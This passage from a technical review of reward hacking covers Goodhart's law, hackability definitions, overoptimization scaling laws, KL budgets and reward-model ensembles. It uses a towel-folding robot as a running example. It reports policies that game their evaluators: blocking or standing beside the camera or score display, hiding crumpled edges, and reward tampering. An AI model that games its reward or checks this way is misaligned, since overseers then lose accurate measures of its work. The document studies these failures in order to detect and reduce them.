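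This prediction is as accurate as the observations allow, but the policy can still exploit it by changing how common the two cases are. An agent that always stands beside the display gets a predicted reward of 7.85 for a true score of 5. Refitting the predictor on new labels lowers the prediction, but it does so for genuine 8s too. If 90 percent of the new episodes that look like 8 are false, the best prediction is 5.3, which is 2.7 points too low for every genuine 8. Observations that showed the score more clearly would let the predictor rate both genuine and false 8s correctly.

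Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case in which a robot fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. They treat *reward tampering*, in which an agent corrupts the sensors or the computer memory that produce its reward, as a special case of reward hacking.

An expert who watches the same camera can be fooled too. The expert's labels are then wrong, and collecting more of them will not help. In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, who researches learning from human feedback, gives two conditions for a policy that creates false beliefs: people overestimate how good its episodes are, and they rate those episodes higher than they would rate the best policy's.

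Researchers can test for this mechanism by scoring the same attempt from a second camera or by inspecting the towel itself. If the new score is much lower than the score from the original camera, the policy is gaining reward from how the attempt looks.

### Goodhart's law

The general idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into four forms:

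- *Regressional*: choosing a high value of the measure also chooses favorable noise.
- *Extremal*: optimization reaches a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: an action changes the measure without passing through whatever linked it to the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals makes the measure fail.

Selection error is regressional and extrapolation is extremal. The other two mechanisms fit less neatly. Patting the towel is causal, because pats and high scores occurred together only because folding caused both. The spinning arm involved a spurious feature and extreme speeds, so it was both causal and extremal. Standing beside the score display matches a kind of causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes students' grades.

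The failure could also count as adversarial, depending on whether the policy is a tool of the person who trains it or a separate agent. Manheim and Garrabrant put "cobra effects" in the adversarial group. The name comes from a possibly untrue story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. A policy trained on predicted reward is in a similar position to the breeders because its incentive comes from the measure. How the measure fails matters more for choosing a remedy than whether the policy counts as an agent.

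### Skalse's definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimizing an imperfect reward could possibly make behavior worse. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two functions are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

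In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the first return and lowers the second.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the predictor gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second plan has twice the true reward. The pair of true and predicted rewards is therefore hackable. If the predictor omits only the kitchen, a plan with a higher predicted reward never has a lower true reward. That plan cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom than the other plan, which can gain at most 1 by cleaning the kitchen.

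This protection fails when policies can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, so its predicted and true returns are both 0.6. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so its predicted return is 0.5 and its true return is 1.5. The predictor scores the first policy higher, though its true return is lower. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same way or one of them gives all policies the same return.

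Practically every predictor fitted to a few labels is therefore hackable under the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, which they acknowledge is conservative. A predictor counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training would never find it. For example, a predictor with independent, normally distributed errors ranks some pairs of attempts in the wrong order, yet choosing attempts by predicted reward still improves true reward on average.

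*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that definition clearly too restrictive and proposes another. The predicted reward must first be correlated with true reward under a reference policy, which makes it reasonable to optimize. The predictor is then hackable if the policy that maximizes predicted reward has a lower true return than the reference policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition. If the towel robot starts with a true return of 5 and ends with a predicted return of 9 and a true return of 7, it has exploited the predictor's errors, but this definition would count that as hacking only if the final true return were below 5.

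### Why low held-out error is not enough

Held-out labels test the predictor only on the old policy's mix of episodes. This is the right test for selection error, which arises within the same set of episodes, but it can almost entirely miss the other kinds of error.

Suppose the robot folds normally in 99.9 percent of its attempts, and the predictor correctly scores these at 6. In the other 0.1 percent, it tucks a crumpled edge out of sight under the towel. The true reward for a tuck is 3, but the predictor gives it 8. The average error is 0.001 × 5, or 0.005 points. A held-out set of 20 attempts has a 98 percent chance of containing no tucks, and even a set of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance. Comparisons are no more informative, because only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one tuck, so the predictor could order 99.8 percent of pairs correctly while scoring every tuck above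 every normal fold.

Training then favors tucks because the predictor scores them two points higher. If each round of training doubles the odds of a tuck, tucks make up just over half of all attempts after ten rounds. By then, the average predicted reward has risen from 6 to 7, while the average true reward has fallen from 6 to about 4.5. The predictor's average error is about 2.5 points, 500 times what it was on the original attempts.

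The held-out error does give a limit on the error under a new policy π:

average error under π ≤ (largest value of π(x) / π_ref(x)) × average error under π_ref,

where π_ref is the policy that produced the held-out episodes and x is any episode. If a behavior can go from 0.1 percent of episodes to all of them, the ratio is 1,000. Guaranteeing an average error below 0.1 points would then require an average error below 0.0001 on the original episodes, which no expert could verify with a few hundred labels.

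Tien and colleagues saw the same problem. Some predictors with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse policies than predictors trained on fewer labels, which had an accuracy of 98.5 percent. When they added certain kinds of noise to the comparisons, test accuracy stayed the same or rose, but the policies became far worse. They also measured how far each predictor was from the true reward function. The predictors trained on noisy comparisons were closer to it than the noise-free ones on the labeled data, but farther from it on the episodes that the trained policies produced.

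## How far can a policy be optimized before true reward falls?

Finding the point where true reward starts to fall requires scoring the policy's behavior repeatedly during training. With a human expert, this could take far more labels than fitting the predictor did. Researchers therefore often replace the expert with a large reward model, called the *gold* model, and treat its scores as the true reward. They train a smaller predictor on a limited number of examples labeled by the gold model, then train a policy on the predictor's scores. Because the gold model can score any output with little effort, they can compare predicted and true reward at every stage.

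*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the best-known version of this experiment. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters, and its predictors had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model compared up to 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. Gao and colleagues then optimized the language model against each predictor by reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the unchanged policy writes n answers and the one the predictor scores highest is kept. Best-of-n sampling amounts to a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

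One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small predictor's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was a rambling answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the correct answer. The gold model makes mistakes too, and this kind of experiment cannot measure them.

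### The curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts and plotted the gain in gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They tried several formulas and chose a different one for each of the two methods. The constants α and β depend on the method, the predictor and its labels.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
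| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the gains at the peaks.

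Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. It falls back to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak with relatively few answers but need vastly more to do worse than the original policy. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

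Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in true reward to behavior unlike the predictor's training examples, which is the extrapolation error described in the previous section.

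A KL divergence that is safe for one optimization method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar predicted reward, and its true reward both rose and fell at larger divergences. Policy size mattered less, as true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less.

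Predictors of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and the loss after 2,000 comparisons was 0.686. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times reduced it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. This threshold is specific to those models and that wide range of prompts. In Shin and colleagues' small maze, 10 to 15 comparisons were enough.

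Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings, including *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) for best-of-n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it even in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate predictor. They used GPT-4's judgments of summaries as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than for either exact formula.

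### What a KL penalty changes

Developers of language models usually limit the change in the policy with a *KL penalty*. The policy then maximizes

average predicted reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger λ keeps it closer to the reference policy. Gao and colleagues varied λ and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the predicted reward but not measurably the gold reward. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

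There is some evidence that a KL penalty can limit overoptimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a variant that periodically resets the reference policy to the current one. In theory, k rounds with penalty strength λ lead to the same policy as one round with strength λ/k. The predicted rewards did match, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

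A KL penalty also treats every change alike, whether or not the predictor has labels for the new behavior. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead penalized only outputs outside the range of the predictor's training data. This avoided the decline in true reward at large KL divergences, which ordinary KL penalties of several strengths did not prevent. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty can keep raising true reward if the predictor's errors are light-tailed, but that a KL penalty does not prevent the failure they found with heavy-tailed errors.

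### How the number of labels limits the gain

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve its average true reward by more than

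σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first of the formula's two limits, σ√(2K), comes from how far the policy may move. The largest of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and a KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of m = e^K responses.

The second limit comes from the number of labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, a label for one response gives no information about any other, so every unlabeled response looks average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labeled response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of all possible responses are candidate answers to a given prompt, at most about 2pM labeled responses are available for it.

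The table shows the limit from the labels alone.

| Comparisons | Largest gain with p = 1 | Largest gain with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3σ | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 4.5σ |

With p = 1, collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the limit only from about 3.3σ to 4.5σ. Making each label relevant to more prompts helps just as much, since 100 comparisons with p = 1 have the same limit as 10,000 with p = 0.01.

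The same proof works for scored episodes, but each label covers one episode instead of two, so the logarithm becomes log(1 + pM). If the towel robot's attempts average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and p is 1, then 100 scores could support an average of at most about 8.0, and 10,000 scores could support at most about 9.3.

This limit assumes that rewards are independent, which rules out most of what a reward predictor is for. If the true reward is a weighted sum of five known features, 80 scored attempts can determine the weights fairly well. The predictor can then rank attempts that nobody has scored, and the gain could exceed the limit. The formula also describes the best possible use of the labels. Its value levels off when K is large and never falls, while a policy trained on a flawed predictor can score far below that value.

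### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and predictors of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They fitted each predictor to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

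For the smallest predictor, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 57.1 percent for one in M. The peaks clearly grow much more slowly than the number of labels. The square root is harder to confirm, because plain log M explained 99.0 percent. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4 percent of the total rise. The square root fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger predictors, but not for the smallest. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest predictor slightly better.

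The fit leaves a and b free, so it supports the logarithmic growth but not the specific limits in the table. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels.

### Setting a KL budget

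In the formula, raising the KL divergence above log(1 + 2pM) cannot increase the possible gain, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. In practice, the permitted change in policy, or *KL budget*, should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Doubling the labels adds at most log 2, or about 0.7, to the budget, and multiplying them by 100 adds at most about 4.6.

The rule is much less reliable for setting the first budget. With p = 1 and 100 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, which best-of-n reaches at about 545 responses. But to prove that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues used a procedure that ranks responses by comparing every pair. With 100 comparisons, it can rank only 14 responses, which takes 91 comparisons and supports a budget of log 14, or 2.6. Gao and colleagues' predictors were near chance with so few comparisons, so the sensible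 budget for them would have been close to zero.

The starting budget therefore has to be measured. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this for best-of-n and similar methods. It uses responses with both predicted and true scores to calculate the n at which true reward should peak. Getting the true scores uses part of the labeling budget, and a set of 20 responses gives little information about the best of 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a softer version of best-of-n that favors high-scoring responses but doesn't always pick them. The best selection strength for this version also depends on the predictor's error.

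Suppose the towel robot's true return peaks at a KL divergence of 2 with 100 scored attempts. With 400, the limit under the rule would rise to 2 + log 4, or about 3.4. The expert should still score some attempts from the new policy before training continues to that limit.

### From language models to control tasks

The studies by Gao and Aouad and their colleagues used comparisons, single responses from language models, and labels from another model. Robot episodes scored by experts differ in all three respects. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robot behavior, but how far a policy can be optimized against such methods remains largely unexplored.

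*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports the closest test. At each step, a simulated robot generated 256 short action sequences around those of a policy that copies recorded behavior, then executed an average weighted toward sequences with high predicted reward. Stronger weighting increased d, measured here between the weighted and unweighted sequences. Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, but the value of d at the peak varied widely. With reward predictors trained on 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, true return peaked at d of about 1.0 for one walking robot and 1.2 for another. With predictors trained on 500 comparisons made by a program, true return fell from the start as d increased when a robot arm opened a drawer or slid a plate, but rose throughout when it opened a window.

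On the drawer task, the initial slope of the curve grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels, which fits the rule. But the slope was negative below about 1,200 labels, so the best optimization budget with fewer labels than that was zero. On the plate task, the slope was still negative at 2,000 labels, and stronger optimization cut the return from 977 to 319.

Bakshi and Bose also derived what the initial slope should be. For small changes, the expected gain from selecting among the sequences is

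√2 × ρ × σ × d,

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true return among the sequences and σ is the standard deviation of their true returns. If ρ is 1, this equals σ√(2K), the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the KL budget. A real predictor achieves only the fraction ρ of it at first. The drawer predictor with 500 labels ordered 88 percent of held-out pairs correctly, yet its ρ on the robot's own candidate sequences was only 0.07. Scoring a few dozen of those candidates would have been a better guide to the budget than either the held-out accuracy or the number of labels.

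Human labels and a program's labels led to different results. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing their true returns, and agreed with the true order on 97.6 percent of the pairs they could decide. Policies strongly optimized against the resulting predictor left the drawer shut in all 20 runs. The cause seemed to be 55 pairs that the researcher had found too close to call. When a program put all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. Labels from a gold model that always gives a definite answer may therefore be more useful than a person's. On the plate task, however, human labels did better, with a return of 1,066 compared with 499 from a program's labels for the same pairs.

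KL divergence adds up over the steps of an episode. An average of only 0.01 per step comes to 4 over a 400-step towel attempt, so a per-step limit is much looser than the same limit on the whole episode. Even a small total divergence can come with a large change in outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* tested a simulated insulin controller with a hand-written proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the distribution of actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best KL penalty on actions, the true return was −73,400, no better than the original policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on the states and actions that the policy visited raised the return to −48,900, compared with −43,400 for training on the true reward.

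Optimizing against a flawed predictor can still help on average. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot pick the best of up to 75 candidate actions, using a simulator with deliberate errors to score them. Across 60 task variants, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for error-free scores. But on a soda-handover task chosen to show the effect, with only ten episodes per setting, going from 5 candidates to 75 cut safe completion from 50 to 10 percent. The number of candidates that works best on average can therefore be far too high for some tasks.

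## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal the predictor's errors?

An *ensemble* is a group of predictors fitted to the same task, and the average of their scores is the predicted reward. If the members give an episode very different scores, most of them must be wrong, so the spread of their scores can be used to measure epistemic uncertainty. But if the members all make the same mistake, the spread stays small however large the error is.

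Suppose the towel robot has K = 5 predictors. They score a drag at 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, and a fling at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The ensemble's score r̄ is the mean of the members' scores rⱼ, and the spread is their variance,

s² = Σ (rⱼ − r̄)² / (K − 1).

The drag has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.005. The fling has a mean of 6 and a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of about 3.2 points). A policy trained on the mean alone would choose the fling, even though the ensemble members' predictions for it vary widely.

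### Building the members

Predictors trained in exactly the same way would give identical scores, so the members of an ensemble must differ in some part of their training. The simplest thing to vary is the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave each of five copies of a pretrained language model a new, random final layer and trained them all on the same data.

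Members can also learn from different resamples of the labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member, so each member learned from a different half of the data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also resampled the data for an ensemble of three reward models. Resampling shows how much a prediction depends on individual labels. If the expert mistakenly gives the only labeled fling an 8, every member fitted to all 80 labels will learn from that 8, but about half of the resampled members will be trained without it. However, each resampled member has only about 40 labels. Coste and colleagues used all the data for every member because predictors trained on less of it perform worse.

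Repeating the pretraining is the option that takes the most compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models with different seeds, which also gave each model a different sample of the pretraining text.

The table compares ways to build five members from a model whose layers each have 4,096 × 4,096 weights.

| Members | Weights to fit for each member | Encoder runs per scored episode | What the members share |
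|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained models | The whole model, twice | 5 | The labels and the type of pretraining data |
| Fully fine-tuned copies | 16.8 million per layer | 5 | The labels and the starting weights |
| Low-rank adapters of rank 32 | 262,144 per layer | 5 | The labels and all the frozen weights |
| Linear heads | 4,097 in total | 1 | The labels and all the features |

Ensemble members that take less compute have more in common, so their errors are probably more alike. Linear heads fitted to the same labels by ridge regression are identical whatever their seeds, because ridge regression has only one best set of weights. Their predictions therefore have zero spread for every episode. The heads differ only if their labels are resampled.

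Merging the members into one model also saves computation. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained eight versions of some of a reward model's layers and averaged their weights. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better merged predictors generally led to higher gold reward than an ensemble of four seeds, and needed only one run per score. But a merged predictor outputs a single score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

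Training on comparisons doesn't determine the zero point of a predictor's scale, so two ensemble members could agree on which attempts are best but give scores three points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each labeled pair, which pulls every member toward the same zero point.

### Why a shared error leaves no disagreement

Let each member's score be the true reward plus an error eⱼ. Suppose these errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The sum of the K errors then has K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean's error,

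(Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²) / K² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The first term, which comes from errors the members share, remains however many there are.

The spread contains none of that shared error. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels the true reward and any error the two have in common, and leaves a difference with variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². Since s² equals half the average squared difference between pairs of members, its expected value is

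(1 − ρ)σ².

If K = 5 members have errors with standard deviation σ = 1 point and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, the error of their mean has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and the expected spread of their predictions, s², is 0.5. The standard formula for the error variance of an average, s²/K, gives 0.1, a sixth of the real value. With 100 members, it would give 0.005, while the real variance would be 0.505.

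The next table keeps K = 5 and σ = 1. Its last column is K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), the number of predictors with independent errors whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Typical disagreement (square root of the expected spread) | Equivalent independent predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
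| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

As the correlation rises, the mean becomes less accurate while the members appear to agree more.

Disagreement can still show which predictions are less reliable if ρ is about the same for every kind of episode. At ρ = 0.5, the error variance of the mean is 1.2 times the expected spread, so flings with ten times the spread of drags also have ten times the error variance. The learner could estimate this factor from held-out labels and multiply every spread by it. But if the policy moves to behavior where ρ is 0.9, the correct factor is 9.2, and the corrected spread will be nearly eight times too small.

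### Why few labels and a shared encoder raise the correlation

Ensemble members fitted to the same small set of labels have the same gaps in their data. In the ridge regression example, attempts with 1, 2 and 3 smoothing strokes had returns of 1, 2 and 2. Suppose three members each leave out a different one of these labels. With the same penalty as before, they predict returns of 4.3, 3.8 and 5.0 for six strokes. If returns level off at 2, the mean prediction of 4.4 is 2.4 too high, about four times the members' standard deviation of 0.6. All three fit a rising straight line, and none has a label that would contradict it.

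Members may agree even more closely on behavior that none of the labels cover. Suppose one feature records whether the towel is in the air, and it is zero in every labeled attempt. Ridge regression gives that feature a weight of zero in every member, so being in the air changes neither their scores nor the spread between them, however much it should affect the score.

Neural networks with random starting weights are less prone to this, because training preserves some of their initial differences where the labels have little effect. Copies of one pretrained model start with nearly the same weights, so they lack most of those differences. They also all miss details that the pretrained model's features leave out, such as a faint crease.

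Gleave and Irving described a trade-off. Staying close to the pretrained model lets a predictor learn from few labels, but it also makes the ensemble's members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. For a robotics laboratory with 100 labels, this pretraining would usually cost far more than the labels.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving first tested whether disagreement could identify useful labels, using human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Starting from 92,858 comparisons with hidden labels, they repeatedly drew 16 at random and revealed the label of the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the predictors were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen labels. A similar method had helped Christiano and colleagues in about three quarters of their robot and Atari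 tasks, so the result may depend on the data as well as the pretrained model.

The test did not show whether the spread was a poor measure of uncertainty or all the labels were about equally useful. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could measure the error of every prediction. The rank correlation between spread and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, spread explained at most 13 percent of the variation in error.

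Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of an error's likely size does not determine the error in each case. Having too few members also explains part of it. If the members' predictions are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 3 of them is off by about 100 percent, and one estimated from 42 by about 22 percent. Most of this noise was therefore gone with 42 members, but the correlation was still low. Gleave and Irving suggested that thousands of members might be enough, but adding members cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

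The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave one summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. An ensemble can therefore accurately estimate its overall error rate but give little indication of which predictions are wrong.

### Optimizing against an ensemble

Even a weak measure of uncertainty may be enough to stop a policy from exploiting one member's mistakes. Coste and colleagues tested this with Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold model provides the true reward. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their predictors had 44 million. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

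- *Mean*: r̄.
- *Worst case*: the lowest score from any member.
- *Variance-penalized*: r̄ − λ × variance, where they divided by K instead of K − 1 to get the variance.

In the towel example, the fling has the higher mean score, 6 points to 5, but the drag has the higher worst-case score, 4.9 to 2. With λ = 0.5, the variance-penalized score is 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 for the fling and almost 5 for the drag.

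Coste and colleagues optimized a language model against five predictors trained on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, combining the predictors' scores into a mean, a worst-case score, or a variance-penalized score. In some runs, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three methods ended with about 30 percent more gold reward than single predictors when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent more when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two did not. The gains look smaller when measured by how often the answers improved, since with noisy labels, answers chosen by any of the three methods beat those chosen by single predictors about 58 percent of the time.

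In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single predictor needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth usually helped little.

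The members' disagreement also grew as the policy trained. With noisy labels, their variance rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20 percent when it maximized the variance-penalized score. In this experiment, exploitation led the policy toward outputs on which the members disagreed.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human labels. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models with five seeds, which gave 25 predictors per task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest predictors, with 3 billion parameters each, were about equally accurate, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same summary only 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26 percent if they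 did not.

Ensemble members with the same pretraining also shared more of their errors. The summary that a predictor scored highest out of 64 received an average of 2.88 from that predictor, 2.63 from others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 2.35 from predictors from different pretraining runs. Comparing a predictor only with others from the same run would therefore reveal less than half as much overrating as comparing it with predictors from different runs.

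The next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. Each predictor chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

| Predictor | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, worst case | 88.3% | 79.2% |

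Here, the ensemble's mean score worked better than its lowest score. Coste and colleagues found that more cautious scoring helps, but that may depend on their noisier labels, smaller predictors and far more numerous candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues also found cautious scoring slightly better when their smaller predictors scored summaries.

Giving the predictors different pretraining did not always prevent overoptimization. For a policy trained on the mean of the smallest predictors, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger reward model's score from −0.37 to −0.82. With single predictors, the score fell from −0.40 to −1.78. The larger reward model had been trained on the same human labels as the predictors, so its scores may understate the damage. Evaluation with a language model not trained on those labels showed more exploitation.

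Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had learned from every member of the ensemble. Policies trained for good summaries wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages about twice as long. When the predictors rewarded only factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The assistant wrote about half its replies as lists, although only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data were lists. Some members favored lists more than others, but the mean of their scores still favored them. Ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

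### What the scores alone cannot reveal

A better formula for disagreement would not solve this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) proved that no calculation on the members' scores can identify an error they all share without further assumptions about those errors. Suppose all five predictors give a score of 8 to a towel with a crumpled edge tucked out of sight. Its true reward could be 8, in which case they are all correct, or 3, in which case they are all off by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them.

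Afrin and Shihab model each score as the sum of the true quality, an offset shared by all responses to a prompt, and an error that depends on the response and averages zero. From this they derive the same two variances as above, except that they divide by K when measuring spread, which multiplies its expected value by (K − 1)/K. Offsets that differ between members also add to the spread, so disagreement can be high even when every member ranks the responses correctly.

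They also calculated how much best-of-n selection can exploit the remaining error. Suppose the error of the mean has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. If the learner selects the highest-scoring of n responses, it overrates that response by an average of at most

b + √(2v × log n),

where b is the average offset. The selected response's true quality is, on average, at most 2√(2v × log n) below that of the best of the n.

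For five predictors with ρ = 0.5, σ = 1 and normal errors, v is 0.6. With no offset, the best-scoring of 100 attempts is overrated by at most 2.35 points on average. Adding more such predictors could never lower this limit below 2.15, because v cannot fall below 0.5. Treating the five predictors as independent would give a limit of 1.36. That limit is not safe, because the actual average would be about 1.9 if all 100 attempts were equally good and the errors were independent from one attempt to the next.

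The guarantee also holds when a search chooses new candidates based on earlier scores, but only if the errors on those candidates still average zero and have the same limits. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition because it shifts the policy toward episodes that the predictors overrate. The guarantee does not apply to heavy-tailed errors.

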